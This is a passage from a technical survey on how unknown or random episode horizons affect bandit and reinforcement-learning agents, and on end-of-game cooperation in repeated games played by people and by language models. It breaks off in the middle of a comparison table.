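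$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} c\sqrt{2^i} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\,c\sqrt{T} \;\approx\; 3.41\,c\sqrt{T}$$

because the last run starts only if $T$ is at least $2^k$. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that multiplying the guess by about 2.62 instead of 2 lowers the factor slightly, to 3.33.

Doubling increases regret by a much larger factor for algorithms whose regret grows only with $\log T$. If the regret is $\log_2 T$, an algorithm that knows the horizon has a regret of about 20 over a million steps. The doubling version needs 20 runs, with a total regret of 190. Besson and Kaufmann prove that the doubling version's regret grows at least as fast as $(\log T)^2$. Squaring the guessed horizon at each restart leads to far fewer restarts and limits the increase to a factor of four. But the learner may then prepare for a horizon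 far longer than the actual one, and whether this method preserves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is still an open question.

In simulations with nine slot machines and 45,678 steps, ordinary doubling restarted too often. Until the second restart, a schedule that jumped from 200 steps to 40,000 could match the algorithm that was given the horizon. Keeping the data from before a restart also improved results, but this works only with some algorithms and has no general guarantee.

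An unknown horizon hurts performance for reasons other than forgetting. In a related problem, a learner divides its trust between two experts and sees how both performed after each step. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) explains that the best choice depends on the time left. If one expert leads by more than the number of remaining steps, the other cannot catch up, so the learner should follow the leader. If the gap is smaller, the learner should still put some trust in the other expert.

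Luo and Schapire (2013), in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, proved that not knowing the horizon can multiply the best achievable regret by at least $\sqrt2$. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, later found the exact figures for the two-expert case. For long horizons, the best guarantee is about $0.399\sqrt{T}$ if the learner knows $T$, and $0.653\sqrt{t}$ at every step $t$ if it doesn't. Over 10,000 steps, this is a regret of about 40 compared with 65. The unavoidable increase is therefore about 64%, much less than the bound for doubling allows.

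Some algorithms avoid restarts by adjusting a setting as time passes. For example, a standard method for learning from many experts normally uses the known horizon to set its learning rate. If it uses the current step number instead, as if every step were the last, its regret bound rises only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Luo and Schapire warn that the same substitution fails for the algorithm that is optimal when the horizon is known.

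These guarantees apply to problems in which a bad choice loses reward but leaves the same choices available next time. The doubling trick can fail badly when an action is irreversible. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that first guesses a horizon of ten steps jumps at step 10, lands in the trap and cannot restart. The packing machine's controller would likewise break the machine at the end of the first horizon it guesses. If an agent has no information about when the task will end, the safer plan is to act as if the end were far away. This means never jumping, which scores one point less than the best plan, and always running the machine at normal speed, which packs two fewer crates than the best plan however long the shift is.

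## Does a random stopping time remove end-of-horizon effects?

An agent that knows the chance of stopping at each step can do better than one that assumes the end is far away. A designer may make the stopping time random so that the agent never knows which step is the last. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, this removes any change in behaviour near the end, but it can also lead the agent to take the same risks throughout the episode.

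### Why a constant chance of stopping acts as a discount

Suppose an episode continues after each step with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The agent always gets a first step, gets a second with probability δ, and gets a third with probability δ². The average episode length is $1/(1-\delta)$ steps, or ten steps when δ is 0.9.

Let $N$ be the number of steps before the stop and $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, which counts only if the episode gets that far. The coin tosses don't depend on the agent's actions, so the average total reward is

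$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge t)\,\mathbb{E}[R_t] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{\,t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R_t]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R_t]$ on the right is the average reward at step $t$ of a task that never stops. The right-hand side is the discounted return over an endless horizon, with δ as the discount factor. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policies are best in both problems. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this and trace the result to a 1970 book by Derman.

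The optimal value therefore depends only on the state:

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, an agent that has survived 500 steps has the same prospects as one that has just started in the same state, so a stationary policy is optimal. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) points out that a stationary policy may not be enough if the discount changes over time.

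The equivalence holds only for averages. With δ at 0.9, the packing machine at normal speed packs 10 crates per episode on average, which is also its discounted return if it runs forever. But the number packed in a single episode has a standard deviation of about 9.5, all of it due to the random stopping time. A learner that averages complete episodes therefore needs about 90 of them to reduce its standard error to one crate.

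### Taking the risk at every step or at none

In the Last Moment problem, a jump earns 1 and then costs 1 for every further step. After a jump, the agent can expect $\delta/(1-\delta)$ more steps in the trap, so the jump is worth

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = \frac{1-2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

If δ is above one half, this is negative and the agent should never jump. If δ is below one half, the agent should jump at once, because the episode might stop before it gets another chance. No value of δ makes it best to wait first and jump later.

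The Queue of Cars works the same way. A car one slot from the exit gets out with probability $0.5/(1-0.5\delta)$ if it always waits its turn, and $0.8/(1-0.1\delta)$ if it always overtakes. These probabilities are equal when δ is 6/7, or an average episode of seven steps. Overtaking is best at every step when δ is lower than that, and waiting is best at every step when δ is higher. The next table compares a random stop with a known time limit of the same average length, for a car that starts in the last slot.

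| Stop | Best policy | Chance of reaching the exit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit of 5 steps | wait, then overtake on the last step | 98.8% | 0.6% |
| Random, average 5 steps (δ = 0.8) | always overtake | 87.0% | 10.9% |
| Known limit of 10 steps | wait, then overtake on the last step | over 99.9% | 0.02% |
| Random, average 10 steps (δ = 0.9) | always wait | 90.9% | 0 |

A random stop after an average of five steps makes a crash about 17 times as likely as a known limit does. The agent treats every step as if it might be the last, whereas with a known limit it usually gets out before it needs to overtake. A random stop after an average of ten steps removes the risk of a crash.

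The threshold is 6/7 in all nine slots because the chance of advancing before the stop is the same in each. With a known limit, however, a car further from the exit should start overtaking earlier.

A pass mark can create a similar threshold. In the earlier test, an agent needs two points to pass, and at each step it can take either one sure point or a 30% chance of two. If the test stops at a random time and the agent has no points yet, it should gamble when δ is below 3/7 and take the sure point when δ is above 3/7, however long it has been playing.

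A random stop does not by itself prevent stalling. If carrying the cup is worth −2 points on average, the robot still does best by leaving it alone. But if carrying it is worth +2, a random stop gives the robot a reason to start at once, since each step of delay multiplies the expected gain by δ.

### When the chance of stopping changes

The hazard rate at a step is the probability that the episode stops there, given that it has got that far. If the episode continues with a constant probability $\delta$ at each step, the hazard rate is $1-\delta$. With a known time limit, the hazard rate is 0 until the last step, where it is 1. Fedus and colleagues define the hazard in continuous time as a rate $\lambda$, so that $\delta = e^{-\lambda}$. A 10% chance of stopping at each step corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.105.

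Other distributions of the stopping time can bring the end-of-horizon effect back. Suppose the stop is equally likely to come at any step from 1 to $N$, where $N$ is now the longest possible episode. At step $t$, there are $N-t+1$ possibilities left, so the hazard is

$$\frac{1}{N-t+1}$$

which rises to 1 at step $N$. In the Last Moment problem with $N = 10$, the agent should wait until step 9 or 10 and then jump. Both are equally good, with an average score of 0.1, because the episode usually stops before then.

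Uncertainty about when the episode ends lengthens the risky period for a car one slot from the exit. If the time limit is known, the car should overtake only on the last step, but if the stopping time is uniformly distributed up to step $N$, it should overtake whenever at most seven steps could remain, including the current one. If $N$ is 20, the car should start overtaking at step 14.

The hazard an agent expects can also fall over time. Fedus and colleagues describe a 1998 result by Peter Sozou about an agent that faces a constant hazard but doesn't know its size. If the agent's belief about the hazard rate is an exponential distribution with mean $k$, which makes low rates more likely than high ones, its chance of surviving for time $t$ is $1/(1+kt)$, the same as the hyperbolic discount. Each step the agent survives is evidence that the hazard is low, so it has reason to become more patient.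 With $k = 1$, the chance of stopping is 1/2 after the first step, 1/3 after the second and 1/4 after the third, provided the agent reaches that step. A car in the last slot should then overtake during the first five steps and wait from the sixth onwards.

| Stopping time | Hazard at step $t$ | When a car in the last slot should overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit $T$ | 0, then 1 at step $T$ | last step only |
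| Constant chance | $1-\delta$ | always or never |
| Uniform on 1 to $N$ | $1/(N-t+1)$ | last seven possible steps |
| Unknown constant hazard, $k=1$ | $1/(t+1)$ | first five steps only |

For the last two distributions, the hazard depends on how many steps have passed, so the agent needs a clock. A random stop therefore removes that need only if its hazard is constant.

Fedus and colleagues tested the effect of an unknown hazard in a small task called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path $i$ takes $i^2$ steps and gives a reward of $i$ at the end. Each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with $k = 0.05$. An agent that learned values with the matching hyperbolic discount estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single ordinary discount. When the hazard came from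 a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were closer, at 0.235 for the hyperbolic discount and 0.266 for the best ordinary one. The agent makes only one decision per episode, so the experiment doesn't test whether it becomes more patient the longer it survives.

### Learning when episode lengths vary

The first equality in the proof above holds for any stopping time that doesn't depend on the agent. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, use it to turn a task with random episode lengths into an endless task with a general discount. The weight on the reward at step $t$ is

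$$\gamma(t) = P(N \ge t)$$

where $N$ is again the random length. For every policy, the average total reward over random lengths equals the discounted return with these weights. Backward induction then multiplies the value of the next state by $\gamma(t+1)/\gamma(t)$, which is one minus the hazard:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma(t+1)}{\gamma(t)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

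The same formula covers a known time limit, where the ratio is 1 before the limit and 0 at the limit. Chen and Allen likewise treat finite-horizon problems as a special case of discounts that vary with time.

The recursion has no last step to start from if episodes can be arbitrarily long. Mandal and colleagues cut it off where the remaining weights add up to less than a chosen tolerance, and start there from an upper bound on the value. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

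They measure its regret against the best policy that knows the environment and the distribution of lengths, but not when a particular episode will stop. With a constant continuation probability, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, the regret is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAK}}{(1-\delta)^{1.5}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. But the theorem applies only when $K$ is at least $S^3A/(1-\delta)^4$. For 20 states, 5 actions and δ at 0.9, this is 400 million episodes.

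Learning is slower when very long episodes are more common. For example, when $P(N \ge t) = 1/t^2$, the regret grows as $K^{2/3}$. The learner can estimate the distribution from the lengths of past episodes, updating its estimate after blocks of episodes that double in size. With this estimate, the regret bound for a constant hazard stays the same up to logarithmic factors, while the bound for the $1/t^2$ distribution rises to $K^{3/4}$ when there are enough episodes.

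Mandal and colleagues also state that these bounds hold against a stronger comparison policy that is given the length of each episode in advance. The packing machine is a counterexample. With δ at 2/3, shifts last three hours on average, and no controller given only the odds can average more than 3 crates. A controller told that a shift will last $h$ hours can run at normal speed until the final hour and then use overdrive, packing $h+2$ crates, or 5 on average. A learner without that information therefore falls at least two crates further behind per episode on average, however much it learns. The regret bound makes sense only against a policy with the same information about when the episode will end.

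Mandal and colleagues tested their algorithm on a taxi task on a 5-by-5 grid, in ten trials of 100 episodes each. They compared it with versions of an existing method that assumed a fixed horizon of 10, 20 or 30 steps. Their algorithm had lower regret when δ was 0.95 or 0.975, and otherwise did about as well as the best alternative or better. When δ is 0.95, episodes last 20 steps on average, but the version that assumed exactly 20 steps did worse than their algorithm.

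The Last Moment problem shows why the average episode length can be a bad substitute for the distribution of lengths. With δ at 0.9, an agent that assumes a limit of ten steps jumps at step 10 if it gets that far. This loses 3.1 points on average, while never jumping loses nothing.

### When the agent's actions affect the stop

These equivalences fail if the agent can influence when the episode ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant discount may misrepresent the stopping time when it depends on states or actions. The discount then has to vary with them. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with a continuation probability of 0.9, for an average total of 10. If it can give up half of each reward to raise the probability to 0.96, delaying the stop increases its average total to 12.5.

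Designers can use this dependence to discourage dangerous actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lowers the continuation probability whenever an action breaks a limit, such as a maximum torque on a joint. In most of its formulas, the discount γ becomes $\gamma\alpha(s,a)$, where $\alpha(s,a)$ is the chance of continuing after that action, and the immediate reward shrinks by the same factor. A simulated humanoid with 90 muscles trained this way matched an existing method's peak gait realism, with its best result coming after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the other method. The approach does not guarantee that the robot will never break a limit.

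In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance of termination depends on the total cost of the agent's past actions. An observer who has already seen several mistakes may be more likely to intervene after the next one. The current situation therefore isn't enough to predict the chance of termination, so the method adds the accumulated cost to the state.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues study the effect of such stops on policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average return. In many tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, so improving the policy also shortens the episode. If $L$ is the number of steps in an episode, the gradient is

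$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\pi[L]\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where the second average is over all the steps in a large set of episodes. A learner that draws individual steps from this pool gets the second average but may leave out the first factor, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]$. The direction of the update is still right, but its size is wrong.

The average episode length changes as the policy improves, so the designer cannot account for it with a fixed learning rate. If the learner instead adds up the terms within each complete episode, the sum already includes this factor. Ribera Borrell and colleagues prove that no other term appears, even though the stopping time depends on the policy.

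They tested the correction on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The car lost at least 1 point per step, and episodes ended only when it reached the goal. The average episode length fell from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training, so leaving out the factor made the effective learning rate rise about a hundredfold. They used the best learning rate for each method, which was 0.05 without the factor and 0.0001 with it. On these figures, the uncorrected updates were about 20 times smaller than the corrected ones at the start and five times larger at the end. The corrected methods did much better, while the uncorrected one eventually produced such long episodes that it ran out of memory.

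The correction also sped up learning for a two-jointed robot arm. In a 20-dimensional molecular dynamics simulation, where the aim was to reach a rare state quickly, the corrected methods learned about twice as fast. All these experiments used plain gradient ascent. Many practical methods rescale their updates automatically, which might reduce the benefit. Ribera Borrell and colleagues leave combining their correction with PPO to future work.

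### A hidden time limit is not a random stop

Hiding a fixed time limit from the agent can provide the benefits of a random stop in the first episode. If the agent thinks that every limit from 1 to $N$ is equally likely, it should act as it would with a uniform random stop. But once the episode ends, an agent that has counted its steps knows the limit.

Suppose an agent plays the Last Moment problem 100 times with a hidden limit of ten steps. It can wait throughout the first episode, count the steps, and then jump at step 10 in each of the others, for a total of 99 points. If the stop is random with δ = 0.9, the best average is 0 however many episodes the agent plays, because it can learn the odds of stopping but not when the next episode will end. This difference also matters in repeated games, where a random ending can remove the known last round.

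Varying the time limit is not enough to remove end-of-horizon effects if the agent can predict the limit. An agent that remembers past episodes could learn a schedule that alternates between 10 and 20 steps, or notice that longer episodes start in a different place.

Episodes that stop at random but have a maximum length also have a predictable end. If δ is 0.9 but no episode can exceed 50 steps, the hazard rises to 1 at step 50. An agent in the Last Moment problem should jump at step 50, although fewer than 0.6% of episodes get that far. The agent will rarely reach that step in training, so a designer may not discover what it does there.

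### What a random stop costs

A random stop often interrupts useful work. If a task takes 100 steps, a known limit of 100 steps makes every episode long enough to finish it. With random stopping and δ = 0.99, episodes also last 100 steps on average, but only 37% are long enough to finish the task.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a bound that helps to estimate this cost. It considers tasks that pay only on success and take at most $H$ steps, and shows that discounting reduces the measured chance of success by at most ξ if

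$$\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$$

A constant chance of stopping is equivalent to a discount, so the same bound applies to δ. To keep the loss below 5 percentage points in a 100-step task, δ should be at least 0.99949. Episodes would then last about 1,950 steps on average, almost 20 times as long as the task.

A random stop also shortens the effective horizon of an agent that already discounts later rewards. The discount factor γ and the continuation probability δ multiply, so if both are 0.99, the combined discount is 0.9801 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. Later penalties deter the agent less because the episode may stop before they arrive.

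The designer can reduce the lost work by guaranteeing a minimum number of steps before the coin tosses begin. Consider a car that starts nine slots from the exit, in episodes that last 30 steps on average:

| Stop | Chance of reaching the exit |
|---|---|
| Known limit of 30 steps | over 99% |
| 21 guaranteed steps, then δ = 0.9 | 94% |
| Random from the start, δ = 29/30 | 57% |

With either random stop, the car's best policy is to wait its turn at every step. The guaranteed steps recover most of the lost success without making overtaking worthwhile. An undamaged car still has a good chance of getting out after the guaranteed steps end, so the random period acts as a terminal value. But if δ were below 6/7 in that period, overtaking would be the best choice there, and a car might have reason to start overtaking before the period begins.

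## What does a known last round do to cooperation?

The driver in the queue of cars and the robot with the cup act alone, so a known end changes only their own choices. An agent that deals repeatedly with another agent also has to consider how the other will respond later, and after the last round there is no later. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In its most common version, a player earns these points:

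| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other player defects. If both players defect for this reason, they earn 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Playing many rounds seems to give them a reason to cooperate, because each player can punish a defection by defecting later. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10 each.

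### How cooperation unravels

Suppose Ana and Ben both want as many points as possible and both know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round 10, neither can punish the other later for defecting, so both defect. In round 9, each expects the other to defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn anything later and both defect again. The same reasoning, which is backward induction with two players instead of one, applies to every earlier round.

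*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a donation game, in which a player can give up some reward to help another. If everyone will defect in all later rounds, helping now lowers the donor's immediate reward without changing its future reward, so the donor does better to defect. The proof works for any number of rounds, whether ten or a thousand.

The argument requires both players to be sure about when the game ends and about each other. Ana has a reason to defect in round 9 if she believes that Ben wants only points and knows that round 10 is the last. For the argument to reach round 8, she must also believe that Ben believes the same about her, and each earlier round requires another layer of belief. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

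The players must also be able to treat the last round differently from the others. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) studies players who cannot. Its example uses grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Each player follows this strategy with the same probability at every point in the game, so nobody can abandon it in the last round alone. With the payoffs above, full cooperation is then stable in any game of at least three rounds.

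Against a grim-trigger partner, an agent earns 30 points over ten rounds if it always cooperates and 14 if it always defects. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32, but an agent without a clock can't carry it out because it can't tell when round 10 has come.

### What a random ending changes

Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability δ, so neither player ever knows that a round is the last. Both follow grim trigger. If Ana keeps cooperating, she earns 3 points in every round. If she defects now, she earns 5 points in this round and 1 in each later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

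$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, so δ must be at least one half. The threat to punish is believable because, once both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

At δ = 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average. Cooperation can therefore survive in a very short game with a random ending, although it unravels in a game of exactly a thousand rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, is more forgiving and needs a longer game on average to sustain cooperation. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in the next, so cooperation requires δ to be at least two thirds.

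A random ending makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to always defect, both do best by defecting, whatever the value of δ.

Players can also create a punishment that works in the last round. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), they put down deposits at the start, which they can lose by defecting. With the payoffs above, a player who would lose more than 2 points for defecting has no reason to defect in round 10. Like the terminal values discussed earlier, the deposit makes the last action matter after the game.

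### Cooperation as a reputation

Even with a known end, doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed this for players who are unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour. In the best-known version, one player thinks the other might always play tit-for-tat. The other player, even if calculating, can then profit from imitating tit-for-tat until the end is near.

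This three-round example uses grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat to simplify the arithmetic. Ana wants as many points as possible. She thinks Ben is equally likely to always follow grim trigger or to try to maximize his own points, as she does.

Ana will defect in round 3 whichever kind of player Ben is, so a calculating Ben loses nothing by defecting in round 2. Ana can foresee this, but she still does better to cooperate in round 2, because she then expects 1.5 points in that round and 3 in round 3, when she will defect and Ben may still cooperate. If she defects in round 2, she expects 3 points in that round but only 1 in round 3.

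A calculating Ben therefore has a reason to hide what he is. If he cooperates in round 1, he earns 3, 5 and 1 points over the three rounds, or 9 in total. If he defects in round 1, he reveals that he is calculating and earns 5, 1 and 1, or 7 in total. So he cooperates in round 1. Ana does too, because she can expect 7.5 points in total, compared with 7 if she starts by defecting.

In a longer game, a smaller chance that the other player will reciprocate is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Ben either follows grim trigger or always defects, and Ana cooperates until he defects or the last round arrives, then defects. Over ten rounds, she earns 32 points if Ben follows grim trigger and 9 if he always defects. Defecting throughout would earn her 14 and 10. She should therefore start by cooperating if she thinks the chance that Ben follows grim trigger is greater than 1 in 19.

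In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well. But reputation cannot explain cooperation in the last round, where a player who wants only points defects whatever either player believes. The last round is therefore the best place to look for players who care about something besides points.

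### What people do

People usually cooperate for much of the game and stop near the end. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Embrey and colleagues (2018) for this pattern. As people play more games, the first defection tends to come earlier, as if they were learning backward induction a step at a time. This change is slow, and some cooperation remains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%, citing Embrey and colleagues among others.

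Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also found that cooperation unravelled slowly in simulations of strategies that compete over time. Partial cooperation could last for long periods before cooperation died out.

In a 2005 experiment, Dal Bó compared games with a known ending to games with a random ending and the same average length. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces the results. In games averaging four rounds, people cooperated 21% of the time if they knew the number of rounds and 38% if the ending was random. In games averaging two rounds, the figures were 10% and 27%. In one-round games, people cooperated about 10% of the time, whether the instructions described the game as lasting one round or as having no chance of continuing.

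### Three patterns in ten-round games

Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, collecting 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation. Four of these were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with the payoffs above. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number, so every model had the information to anticipate the end.

The models performed about as well as one another in coordination and competition games, but their overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often selected models cooperated in particular rounds, averaged over the cooperation games.

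| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 5 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

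Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. These are the clearest cases, and some models fit none of the patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9.

Gemini 3 Pro applied backward induction only to the last round. Had it followed the argument all the way back, it would have defected from the start. Defecting only in the last round is the best possible plan against an opponent that plays grim trigger or tit-for-tat, and it earns 32 points. Affonso compares this plan to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described.

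The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Like the other frontier models in the study, it played only against scripted opponents, some of which always defect. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these two rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10. Its cooperation rate in that round may therefore reflect its opponents' behaviour as much as its own.

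A model that plays tit-for-tat to the end would cooperate nearly every time with a partner that had just cooperated. This fits the supplementary material, which reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 100% of the time with a script that always cooperates, so they did not defect even in round 10. The human figure of 10% to 20% is a poor comparison because people in those experiments faced partners who were likely to defect at the end, whereas the models faced scripts.

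The data are more limited than the total number of decisions suggests. Each frontier model played each combination of game and opponent only once, so Claude Opus 4.6 played 72 cooperation games in total. The averages also include games in which no single selfish choice is always best, such as El Farol Bar, where players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are too small to explain the gap between 57% and zero.

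### Why the motive remains unclear

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself. Fairness and mutual benefit come up in their written reasoning even in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. But Affonso concedes that these models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. A model that has learned tit-for-tat as a good way to play this famous game would make the same choices, and could also write about fairness.

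A model's cooperation in the last round may also depend on how it interprets the instructions. People in a laboratory usually earn money for points, whereas a language model has to infer what its user wants from the description of the game. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal and the cover story but did not run these tests at scale. If a model cooperated in round 10 when given no particular goal but defected when asked to maximise its own points, that would show it understood the last round and had cooperated for some other reason.

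Constant defection is ambiguous too. GPT-5 Nano may have reasoned back from round 10 to round 1, or it may have treated every round as the only one. Jung and colleagues found this latter mistake in small open models trained to reason step by step. One of them, Qwen3-8B, assumed its opponent would cooperate with probability $p$, calculated that cooperating would earn $3p$ and defecting $4p+1$, and therefore defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how the opponent will respond in later rounds.

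Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total. They tested it against opponents programmed to be generous or exploitative. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with the two kinds rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. Its earlier defections therefore came at least partly from not looking far enough ahead, which is the opposite of reasoning backward from a distant last round.

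### Models that respond to the wording

A model can react to the type of ending without working out what that ending implies. Teo (2026) studied this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played a public goods game, in which each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the group as a whole gains 0.6.

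The models were told either that the game would last ten rounds or that it had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens when the ending was random. This fits the theory, since grim trigger can sustain full contributions in this game once the continuation probability δ reaches one half. The smaller models, and models without instruction tuning, contributed about the same under both descriptions.

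No model worked backward from the known last round. People typically contribute less as the game goes on, by 0.91 tokens per round in the data Teo used for comparison, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Even when the prompt included the sentence "This is the final round", the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. One weakness of this test is that the example prompt in the appendix lists only two earlier rounds of a ten-round game, so a model that received it had conflicting information about how many rounds were left.

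Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models, such as those in Affonso's study that defected in the last round. Capability cannot be the whole explanation, because the Claude Opus models were also highly capable and mostly kept cooperating.

Zheng and colleagues found an even clearer effect of wording when they gave six models the instructions from the 2005 human experiment. On average, the models cooperated 16% of the time when told there would be one round and 33% when told the chance of a second round was zero, although the two games are identical. Nearly all of the difference came from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 37.5% of the games described as one round and in every game described as having no chance of continuing. The study was small, with about 32 choices per model in each of these conditions, but a difference this large is unlikely to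 be due to chance.

Raising the chance of continuing from 50% to 75% made people cooperate more often, but the models' average cooperation rate stayed at about 38%. The models responded to the mention of a possible future but not to how likely it was. The increase should have mattered because, with the payoffs in this experiment, grim trigger requires the chance of continuing (δ) to be at least 54%.

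Models also make mistakes when they do try to calculate the horizon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Gemini model that faced a 75% chance of the game ending after each round. The model wrote that it expected four rounds and gave this as a reason to cooperate, but the correct average is 1.33 rounds. With a continuation probability δ of only 0.25, it would have done better to defect against a grim-trigger player.

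### An endgame that nobody had announced

An experiment can test for a last-round effect only if the players know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) withdrew an earlier comparison that didn't meet this condition. They had compared cooperation with the universal defection predicted for a game with a known end. They later found from their records that every game lasted 15 rounds but the prompt gave only the number of the current round. Players who don't know when a game will end can have good reason to cooperate.

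They also found that much of the apparent decline in cooperation was a recording error. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software counted as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. Cooperation seemed to fall to 76% when the empty answers were included, but it stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15 among valid answers. Without the correction, a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of the token limit for a strategic response to the end of the game.

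### Cooperating for its own sake or while it pays

An agent that cooperates only while it pays should stop when the other player can no longer respond. It should also cooperate more when the future becomes longer or more certain. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe behaviour of this kind in Gemini Pro, in games where agents compete for a resource or choose how much to produce. From the model's choices and written reasoning, they derived a formula for the weight that it gives to other agents' profits. This weight is proportional to

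$$\frac{T-t}{T}$$

so it shrinks steadily and reaches zero in the last round, when the model makes the choice that is best for itself alone. Their instructions for the resource game explicitly recommended cooperating and punishing anyone who took advantage, so the initial cooperation was not entirely the model's own idea. The return to selfish play is more informative.

An agent that values cooperation for its own sake would still cooperate in the last round with a partner that had cooperated so far. An agent that never thought about the end would do the same, so last-round cooperation alone cannot distinguish them. A useful test would combine several observations:

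| Agent | Last round with a cooperative partner | When the future becomes more likely | When asked to maximise its own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values cooperation for its own sake | cooperates | little change | can identify the last-round gain |
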